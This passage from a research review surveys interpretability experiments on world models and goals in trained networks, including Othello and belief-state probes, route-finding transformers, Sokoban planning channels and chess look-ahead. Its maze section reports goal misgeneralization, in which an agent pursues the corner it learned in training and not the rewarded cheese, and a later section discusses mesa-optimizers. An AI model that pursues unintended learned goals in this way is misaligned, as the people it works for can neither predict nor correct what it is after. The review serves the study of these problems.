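The procedure for extracting a world model depends on the goal even more directly. Richens and colleagues describe it as the missing third method alongside planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model, and their method derives a model from a policy and a goal. The robot's choice between beeping and flashing is informative about the door only if the robot is trying to satisfy the goal it received. If it prefers to beep for some other reason, the procedure will still return a number, but the wrong one. A researcher who assumes the robot has the intended goal in order to extract a model therefore cannot use that model as evidence that the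 robot has that goal.

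## Experiments on state in networks trained on games and artificial sequences

The theorems show that a capable agent must carry certain information, but not what form it takes in a trained network. Board games and artificial sequences are useful for studying this because researchers know the true state at every step. A short program can replay a game and compute the exact position after each move, which provides enough labels to train a probe. The same program can compute what would follow from a different position, such as which moves would become legal if one piece changed colour. Researchers can therefore edit a network's activations and compare the result with an exact prediction.

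Nearly all the networks in these experiments learned only to predict the next item in a sequence, so the results provide evidence about state but little about goals.

### A board inferred from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can change discs far from the new one, so the colour of a square late in the game depends on much of the move list.

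Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The researchers did not give the network the rules or the layout of the board, so nothing in its input showed that square C4 is next to B4. They trained one version on about 110,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the random-game version, 5% for the championship version and 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained a further version on data that left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. This version made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time on move lists it had never processed.

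The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time on the network trained on random games, and about 27% of the time on an untrained network, so training seemed to have added little. The error of probes with one hidden layer fell to 1.7% at the best layer of the trained network but stayed above 25% in the untrained one.

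To test whether the network used this record, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations in a given position until the probe's output for one square changed to a different state. They had to repeat the adjustment over several layers, because later layers brought back information from earlier moves that the edit had not touched. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing legal move and each predicted illegal move as an error. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors per position, while its original predictions averaged 2.68 when compared with the same altered board. On boards that no legal game can reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorised games cannot easily explain the result on these boards, because none of them appeared in a training game.

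The same edits showed that training affects how a network uses its record of the board. In the network trained on random games, the squares that most influenced a predicted move were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, as one would expect of a network that imitates expert play.

### From "black or white" to "mine or theirs"

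Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong labels. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both if the current player's discs are labelled "mine" and the opponent's "theirs". A linear probe for "mine, theirs or empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, while one for "black, white or empty" never exceeded 75%.

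The gap arises because a disc's colour is the product of two signs. Let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc belongs to the player to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and let $p$ be $+1$ on Black's turn and $-1$ on White's. The product $mp$ is then $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one. A linear probe cannot recover this product, but a probe with a hidden layer can, as with the code that marked buildings A and B by matching or opposite signs. The 2022 probes had been computing colour from a simpler record that the network already held.

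Once Nanda and colleagues had the right labels, they could edit the network's representation of the board by adding a single direction to the activations. This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one.

They also found that the board does not explain everything the network does, even though it passes the intervention test. If the network always worked out the board before the legal moves, the complete board should become readable at an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game onwards, the moves often became readable first. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with only 0.11 errors, so the network appears to use both the board and a shortcut.

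Moving activations in a straight line works for changing Othello squares, which have only three possible states, but it can fail for continuous quantities. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a network that predicts the next image of a car in a valley from the current image and a random push to the left or right. The activations for different car positions form a curve. When the researchers moved the activations along this curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hill. When they moved them in a straight line between two points on it, the image became garbled or the car jumped to a third place. A steering experiment may therefore fail because it moves the activations off the curve, even though the network represents the quantity.

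### Belief states with a predictable shape

A list of Othello moves determines the board exactly. Many other sequences leave the state uncertain, so that an ideal predictor would need a belief state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers do this, using hidden Markov models. These are processes that move at random among a few hidden states and emit a token at each move. Let $\eta$ be the list of probabilities that an observer assigns to the hidden states, and let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. After observing $x$, the correct new belief is

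$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where multiplying by the column of ones, $\mathbf{1}$, adds up the entries, so that the new probabilities sum to one.

One of their processes emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its hidden states are $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_R$, named after what the process will emit next. An observer who starts at a random moment assigns probability 1/3 to each. The first token can be 0 in two ways. Either the process started in $S_0$, which has probability 1/3, and is now in $S_1$, or it started in $S_R$ and the random bit was 0, which has probability $1/3 \times 1/2 = 1/6$, and is now in $S_0$. Dividing each probability by their total of 1/2 gives a belief of 2/3 in $S_1$ and 1/3 in $S_0$. If the second token is 1, it must have come from $S_1$, since $S_0$ always emits 0, so the process is now in $S_R$.

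If the tokens arrive in the opposite order, 1 and then 0, the same calculation gives equal belief in $S_0$ and $S_1$. After either "01" or "10", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the token after that is certain to be 0 if the sequence began with "01", and has only a one in four chance of being 0 if it began with "10". A predictor that stored only its forecast for the next token would lose information it needs one step later, so training on next-token prediction could lead a network to keep the full belief.

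A process called Mess3 has three hidden states and produces three kinds of token. A belief about which state it is in can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. The possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences and fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream to the correct probabilities of the three states. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it persisted when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone had not produced the fractal.

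The researchers used another process to test whether the activations held more than next-token predictions. This process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The researchers measured the distance between the network's representations of each pair of belief states. Distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in these measurements ($R^2 = 0.95$), while distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31%. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

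The experiment is convincing evidence that the belief state is readable and specific, because the theory predicted an intricate shape in advance. It did not test whether the network uses the belief state, because Shai and colleagues did not edit the beliefs to see whether the predictions changed. They also note that they have not shown the network carries out Bayesian updating. They cite a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing beliefs linearly, so good prediction does not require the linear form that training happens to produce.

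*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how attention builds the final pattern by moving information within the belief triangle, and notes that recurrent networks contain the same geometry. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows why a belief vector $\eta$ is convenient to keep. The probability of any continuation $x_1 \ldots x_k$ is $\eta\, T^{(x_1)} \cdots T^{(x_k)} \mathbf{1}$, so every forecast, however distant, is a weighted sum of the current beliefs. The original Mess3 study found the pattern weaker at some points midway through training, and *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) later extended that work to a scaling experiment.

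It is much less clear whether large language models contain anything similar. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states. The beliefs needed to predict ordinary text would have far more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could keep only a compressed version. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B and found 13 groups of features whose activations form candidate triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. The paper calls this preliminary. Unrelated features can together form a triangle even if a position inside it predicts nothing beyond what a single feature does, and the shape can't be checked against the true beliefs because nobody knows them.

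### A route finder without a consistent map

Probes test whether activations match the true state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead tests for contradictions in the network's behaviour. If two histories lead to the same state, a network with a correct model should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should accept at least one continuation after one history that it rejects after the other.

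Checking whether a network's next step is legal can miss severe failures to track state. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Telling two positions apart may require examining sequences of many moves.

The main experiment produced the Manhattan example in the opening section. Vafa and colleagues turned routes through the street network, which has 4,580 intersections, into sequences that give an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. They trained one transformer on each of three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks. All three transformers produced a legal next turn almost every time. When the one trained on unaltered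 shortest paths was given new pairs of origin and destination, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible.

The compression score in the table is how often a network treats two routes to the same state alike. Some continuations are valid from one state but not from another, and distinction recall is the share of these that the network also accepts only from the first state. The network accepts a continuation if it gives each step a probability above 1%. The last three columns show how often the network still completed a valid route when each turn it chose had the stated probability of being replaced by a random legal turn.

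| Training routes | Probe for intersection | Compression | Distinction recall | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Occasional errors in the routes did not explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the reconstruction was much closer to Manhattan.

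The compression score is harsh by definition, because two routes to the same state should show no difference, and a single spurious difference reduces the precision for that pair from 1 to 0. The network trained on random walks failed on half of its states but still handled detours well, so an imperfect map does not always prevent adaptation. The networks trained on shortest paths did much worse on detours, probably because their training routes contained no recoveries from wrong turns. Similarly, the Othello network trained on random games scored well on both measures and kept playing legally after forced moves, while the one trained on championship games failed at once.

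The scores also depend on the 1% threshold, although Vafa and colleagues tried other values and acceptance rules. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) instead searches for sequences that make a network produce an invalid continuation, so it doesn't need a sensitive threshold.

### Testing what carries over to a new task

A network might keep a good record of state for its original task but not use it when learning another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the data fit many. Researchers further train the network itself, rather than a classifier on its activations, on a small invented task whose answers depend only on the true state. They then examine its answers to new inputs. If the network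 relies on state when it learns, then across many such tasks, inputs with the same state should tend to receive the same answers, and inputs with different states should often receive different ones.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planetary positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine how a system will move, so they make up its state. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of that state. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

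In a more direct test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$. For one sample of solar systems, the best formula was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. Each of five samples produced a different formula. A comparison model given the true state recovered Newton's law every time.

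The Othello results were also poor. The researchers randomly assigned 0 or 1 to each board and fine-tuned networks on a small sample. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating move lists that lead to the same board alike, compared with 0.71 for an untrained transformer. For telling different boards apart, it scored 0.62, compared with 0.84 for the untrained one. Learning to play legally gave the network no advantage in using the board for a new purpose.

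Vafa and colleagues partly explained this by finding that the trained networks tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

This can be compatible with the findings of Nanda and colleagues, whose linear probes recovered almost every square and whose edits changed the predictions as expected, because the experiments measure different things. The edits show that the network's existing later layers use the board, while the fine-tuning test measures whether further training will build on it. A network could keep an accurate board in its middle layers and still learn a new task from whatever other features are easiest to use. Both kinds of use matter for a robot entering a new building, which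 may need its stored layout to choose the next turn and to learn an unfamiliar errand.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attributed the orbit result to the training set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Neighbouring bins began with unrelated representations, and training did not fully correct this. A linear readout of position from the token embeddings had an $R^2$ of only 0.86, which is too inaccurate for computing distances and therefore forces. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up.

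The network still did not learn Newton's account when it could use the previous 100 positions. Linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the elliptical orbit with an $R^2$ of 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When the researchers limited the network to the last two positions, probes recovered the force with an $R^2$ of 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. Both networks could predict orbits, the first by fitting a curve to past positions and the second by computing the force at each moment. The curve-fitting network was more accurate over long stretches.

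Liu and colleagues show that transformers can avoid the original failure, but they do not fully rebut the original finding. Every orbit in their data had the same gravitational parameter, so the force depended only on the planet's position, whereas in the original data it also depended on the masses. They also used linear probes rather than training the network on new tasks. Their results support the theorems' conclusion that if several records serve the training task equally well, good performance is not enough to determine which one the network holds. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the force-based network would work in situations far outside its training data.

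### What random networks show about probes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods can produce plausible findings about networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It compares this problem to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

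The paper's basic remedy is to run the whole analysis again on copies of the network with randomised weights. If $B$ is the number of random copies and $k$ of them score at least as well as the trained network, then the probability of so good a result by chance is estimated as

$$\hat p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

With 20 random copies, none of which matches the trained network, $\hat p$ is 1/21, or just under 5%.

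Some familiar results do badly on this test. Linear probes on the activations of BERT, an early language model, can tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer did significantly better than 100 randomized copies of the model. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. Other findings hold, but the effect is smaller. In the small language model Pythia-160m, a probe can predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name with an $R^2$ of about 0.45, using only the embeddings that enter the first layer. Passing these embeddings through random layers reduced the $R^2$ to 0.38. The trained model's last layers scored clearly higher than the random ones, so training had added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

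A probe can score well on a random network because information in the input often survives random arithmetic. In Othello, the move list directly shows which squares are occupied, so a probe that finds the empty squares shows little about what the network has learned. Working out a disc's colour takes computation, and probes for it had an error of 1.7% on the trained network and 25% on the random one. In the taxi networks, the probe found the right intersection for more than 90% of examples after training, compared with 10% in an untrained network. The trained networks' maps were still incoherent, so beating a random network shows that training created the information, but not that the network has organised it into a consistent model.

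Another control is to shuffle the labels, as in the Mess3 experiment, which tests whether the probe could have fitted anything. Randomising a single block of layers helps locate where the network computes the information. Checkpoints from partway through training show whether the record improves along with performance. Most of these controls take little compute even for large models, since they don't require retraining the network.

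Interventions test whether a network uses a representation, but their results can also be ambiguous. The paper gives a simple example in which a network copies its input $X$ into two places, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If researchers set $B$ to zero, the output is still correct, so $A$ alone seems to explain the behaviour. Setting $A$ to zero instead gives equally good evidence for $B$. The two explanations are equally simple, so simplicity can't decide between them. Researchers also need to compare the network with each explanation under the same intervention. If only $A$ mattered, setting $A$ to zero would always make the output 0, but the real network still gives the right answer through $B$.

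Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, set out which conclusions each kind of evidence supports. A successful probe shows an association, meaning that the information can be decoded. An edit shows an average effect on the tested inputs. Neither establishes what would have happened on a particular input under an intervention that nobody made. By this standard, the Othello edits show that changing the recorded board changes the predicted moves in the tested positions. They do not show that the network uses only the recorded board to predict those moves, and the late-game results suggest that it doesn't. They also do not show that the network will rely on the board in a new task, and in the fine-tuning test it did not.

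Joshi and colleagues also explain why more data of the same kind may not show whether a record is specific. If a text's sentiment always changes with its topic, the data cannot separate the two. Artificial worlds make it easy to construct cases where one thing changes without the other. For example, two Othello boards can have different discs but the same legal moves, and the strings "01" and "10" call for different beliefs but the same next-token forecast.

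## Experiments on goals and plans in game-playing agents

Networks trained on move lists and artificial sequences only have to predict what comes next. Game-playing agents choose their own moves, and training rewards them for an outcome, so researchers can ask whether their activations represent that outcome. The delivery robot's goal is whatever makes it turn the mailroom's location into a route there. Storing the location or the route is different from having the goal, because a robot that avoided the mailroom would also need its location and could plan a route around it. Experiments on games have found target locations and plans much more clearly than goals.

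### A maze solver that tracks its cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that an earlier team had trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and those that lead to reward are strengthened. At each step, the network received a picture of a maze and moved an agent by one square or left it in place. The agent was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes went towards the top-right corner, an example of goal misgeneralization.

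Distances in the maze helped predict whether the agent went to the cheese or the corner. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the two split at some square, and the agent reached the cheese in 71% of them. They then fitted a statistical model that used only the distance from the cheese to the corner and the distance from the split to the cheese, each measured both in a straight line and in steps. It predicted the outcome correctly 82% of the time. Straight-line distance mattered even after the model accounted for the number of steps, so the agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in the picture, even when walls made the path long. Mini and colleagues describe the agent as having several goals, with the maze determining which one it pursues. A single fixed rule that weighs nearby cheese against the corner would fit the same statistics.

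Networks that process images arrange their activations in channels, each of which is a grid that lines up with the picture. About halfway through this network there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations. The researchers looked through them and found eleven with high values at the position of the cheese. They then replaced the values in these eleven channels with values from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the agent's choice should change when the cheese is elsewhere in the other maze and stay the same when it is in the same place. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the split changed in 40% of cases when the positions differed and in 11% when they matched. The channels therefore mostly track the cheese, but they also carry a little other information that affects the agent's behaviour.

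The researchers could also often send the agent to a chosen part of the maze by setting the matching activation in one channel to a high value. They measured success by the probability of each step on the direct path to the chosen square, averaged over the path and over all squares. In small mazes without cheese, this average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit.

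Mini and colleagues call the network's goal representations redundant because several channels carry the same position, distributed because no single place in the network holds all the information, and retargetable because changing the recorded position changes where the agent goes. Real cheese affected the agent more than the edits did, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese. Control was only partial because the edits left those other parts untouched and the corner still attracted the agent. The agent was harder to steer to squares far from the path to the corner, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

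A channel that marks the position of the cheese records a target location, and an agent that fled from cheese could use the same channel. Another of the paper's experiments supports this reading. Mini and colleagues computed the network's activations in a maze with cheese, minus its activations in the same maze without cheese. When they subtracted this difference from the activations while the agent was choosing its moves, the agent became much less likely to go to the cheese. Subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. Adding the difference instead had no effect, but if it measured the strength of a motive, one would expect adding it to make the agent more likely to go to the cheese.

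A follow-up, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, examined the last convolutional layer of the same network, where many channels can be read as directions such as "go up" or "go right". Following these directions led to the cheese when it was in the top right, but they often pointed there even when the cheese was elsewhere. The network can therefore represent the cheese's true position in its middle layers and still produce directions to the top right corner in its last convolutional layer.

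### Sokoban agents that nobody taught to plan

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Programs such as MuZero use an explicit model of the game and a hand-written search procedure. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network that had neither, and it rivalled the specialised planners. It also solved more levels when it had to process the opening picture several times before moving. Garriga-Alonso (2023), in *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, took this as a sign of planning and hypothesised that the network holds candidate plans together with evaluations of how well each serves its objective.

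The network, DRC(3,3), has three recurrent layers whose memory carries over from one move to the next. Each layer's memory is a grid that matches the board, with 32 channels. Before every move, the network runs through the three layers three times, feeding the last layer's output back into the first, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each update to a square uses only that square, its immediate neighbours and a summary of the whole board.

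Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish representing a plan from searching for one. By their standard, a network represents a plan if the plan can be read from the network and the network uses it. To count as searching, the network must also produce several full or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the best.

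The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next step off it and which way the agent would next push a box off it. Other probes predicted which box the agent would move next and which target it would fill next. The researchers then edited the agent's activations to change a probe's prediction, and counted how often the agent's action changed to match. The F1 score in the table combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it detects.

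| Probe | Prediction (F1, %) | Action changed, average (%) | Action changed, best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Agent directions | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The best-case column counts an edit as successful if any of the alternative directions works without leaving the box obviously stuck. The researchers added it because the network tended to resist edits that would strand a box. Even by this measure, only the box directions had a strong effect. The probe for these directions correctly predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the one for agent directions but had less influence on the action, so predictive accuracy was a poor guide to what the network used.

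Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained similar probes on another DRC(3,3) network. Each probe used only the 32 activations at one square. Adding activations from neighbouring squares improved the probes little, so the network stores the plan for a square at that square. Probes trained on the raw board did far worse, so the probes on activations were not simply solving the puzzle themselves.

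To test whether the plans affect the agent's behavior, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to a target. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the agent's activations at the squares on the short route, and a direction leading into the long route at its start. When they edited the third layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the pushing levels. Adding random directions of similar size had this effect in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels. Editing the first layer was less convincing for pushing, with 56.2% success against 31.5% for random directions.

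Agent directions controlled almost every walking level in Bush and colleagues' study but few actions in Taufeeque and colleagues' study, and the tests were very different. Bush and colleagues used simple levels with two workable routes and repeated part of their edit at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the agent's current square in thousands of positions from difficult levels, where the rest of the plan still followed the original route. When they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. In a hard level, the boxes also determine much of where the agent has to walk.

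### Plans that improve with time

If the network builds its plan gradually, a plan read out early should be worse than one read out later. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network fifteen extra passes through its layers. The probes' predictions of the agent's later behaviour improved over these passes. They also tested versions of the network saved every million moves during early training. The versions with more readable plans gained more from waiting, which links the plans to the benefit of extra computation.

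In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, six waiting steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. In levels that the agent solved only with this extra time, it would otherwise have pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. Waiting therefore seems to let the agent plan far enough ahead to avoid an immediately attractive push that would block the level.

The agent also sometimes waited, without being told to, by walking in a small circle before touching a box, although every step incurred a penalty. Its plans were worse at the start of these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere, with an F1 score of 51% against 68%. The plan grew by 2.0 squares per step during the circles, compared with 1.4 at other times. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start of a game removed about three quarters of the early circles. Agents trained with the option to stand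 still for a smaller penalty than moving replaced many of the circles with standing still. These results make it likely that training rewarded the circling because it gave the network time to compute.

### How a path grows and disappears

A probe shows what a plan contains but not how the network constructs it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the construction through the weights. They found that many channels can be read directly, without a probe. A high value in a "right" channel at some square means that a box there will move right. They call these path channels, and the small grids of weights that connect them plan extension kernels. A route for a box develops as follows:

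1. Weights that respond to the picture activate path channels beside boxes and targets. The "right" channel might become active at the box, as the start of a route, and just to the left of the target, as the end of one.
2. Extension kernels lengthen each piece. A box pushed right lands one square further on, so activity in the "right" channel at one square spreads to the next. Other kernels do the reverse and extend a piece backwards from the target.
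3. Turning kernels connect different directions. For example, they can activate "down" at the square where a push to the right ends. Their weights are smaller, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks it.
4. Walls, targets and nearby boxes contribute negative values that stop the extension.
5. If a route hits an obstacle, the negative value spreads back along it through the same kernels. This erases the last part of the route and lets an alternative develop.
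6. If two routes leave a square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger remains active.

The kernels in steps 2 and 3 contain part of a world model, because they encode where a box will be after each push. The backward spread in step 5 serves the same purpose as backtracking in an ordinary search program. When two boxes must cross the same square at different times, a separate set of long-term channels stores the second box's direction until the first has passed. The direction then moves to a short-term channel.

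To test this account, the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, which reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference. In a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active when the researchers removed the weights behind the mutual suppression. After they multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, the network, which was trained on 10-by-10 boards, solved a 40-by-40 level.

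Directly editing the agent-movement channels changed the action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% when using the earlier probe. The researchers attribute the probe's lower rate to its having given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. The rate for agent movement was still lower than the 86.3% for box movement, because the agent-movement channels affect the action only when the agent is not pushing a box.

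It is less clear whether the process counts as search. The 2024 study found no record of how good each plan was and tentatively concluded that the network does not search. The 2025 study argues that the strength of a path channel works somewhat like an estimate of value, since targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network chooses the stronger route. However, this strength does not track the reward, because it does not depend on a route's length even though each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The network usually picks the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take a longer one.

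They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They have good evidence for the internal reasoning, but the goal is harder to locate. Eight channels mark objects, mostly targets, yet the rule "boxes belong on targets" does not appear as a separate pattern that one could read and rewrite. It seems to be part of the weights, which start routes at targets and let obstacles erase them.

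### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a conventional search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search program and tested whether the network looks ahead by itself. The network is a transformer that processes each of the 64 squares the way a language model processes a token. The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the same player makes the first and third moves.

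The researchers replaced the activations at one square with those from a slightly altered board. In the middle layers, the square where a piece would land on the third move was unusually important. Replacing its activations at layer 10 reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. One attention connection often carried information from this square back to the square of the first move. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a random network.

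Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found weaker signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move. In puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, disrupting the third move of one line often made the network favour the other, which suggests that it considers more than one continuation. Cruz could not determine whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

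A plan can affect a network's output without deciding it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that Leela would choose at each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the last layers shifted towards quieter and safer moves. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the correct answers. The training target would not have favoured the safe move, because the search used in training put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct one.

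The same network has a second output that estimates who will win. In 97% of these puzzles, this output scored the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose. A researcher who took this estimate to be Leela's goal would fail to predict its move in almost all of these puzzles.

### What each study located

| Study | Target location | Plan | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
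| Mini and colleagues, maze | Position of the cheese, in eleven channels | Not the subject of the study | Inferred from which way the agent goes |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, Sokoban, 2024 | Next target readable, with little effect on actions | Box directions, and more weakly agent directions | No evaluation of plans found |
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | Visible as the end of a planned route | Future movements of boxes and agent | Not separated from the plan |
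| Taufeeque and colleagues, Sokoban, 2025 | Mainly in eight channels for objects | 59 path channels | Path strength resembles a value but ignores length |
| Jenner and colleagues, chess | Not applicable | Third move of the best line | Not the subject of the study |

To find a goal in the stricter sense, researchers would have to change something inside the network and watch it plan competently for a different outcome on the same board. The maze edits come closest, since the agent walked to a new place in an unchanged maze, but they altered where the cheese appeared to be. None of these studies changed the outcome a network pursued while leaving its representation of the board or maze accurate.

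### Are goals encoded at all?

Perhaps nobody has found such a pattern because none exists, as Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Their main argument is multiple realizability, the idea that the same property can take many physical forms. Two networks could both seek cheese through different computations, and even a single network could contain several. A probe trained to detect cheese-seeking in one case may therefore be useless in another.

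Rajcic and Søgaard tested this by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of random points, but the clouds' positions and spreads differed between the tasks. The researchers then used probes to try to identify each network's task from its weights. Once there were enough networks for a reliable result, both linear and non-linear probes did no better than guessing. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of probe could explain the result, but they think the deeper reason is that networks do not encode goals directly.

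The experiment does not support so broad a conclusion, because raw weights are hard to compare across networks. In a network with one hidden layer of ten units, swapping two of the units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged but rearranges the list of weights. The ten units can appear in $10!$ orders, or about 3.6 million, and nothing makes independent training runs settle on the same one. A probe that reads the weights in a fixed order has to give the same answer for all these orders, and 1,000 examples may be far too few to learn that. Its failure would then show that the networks do not order their units in the same way, but would leave open whether each network encodes its task.

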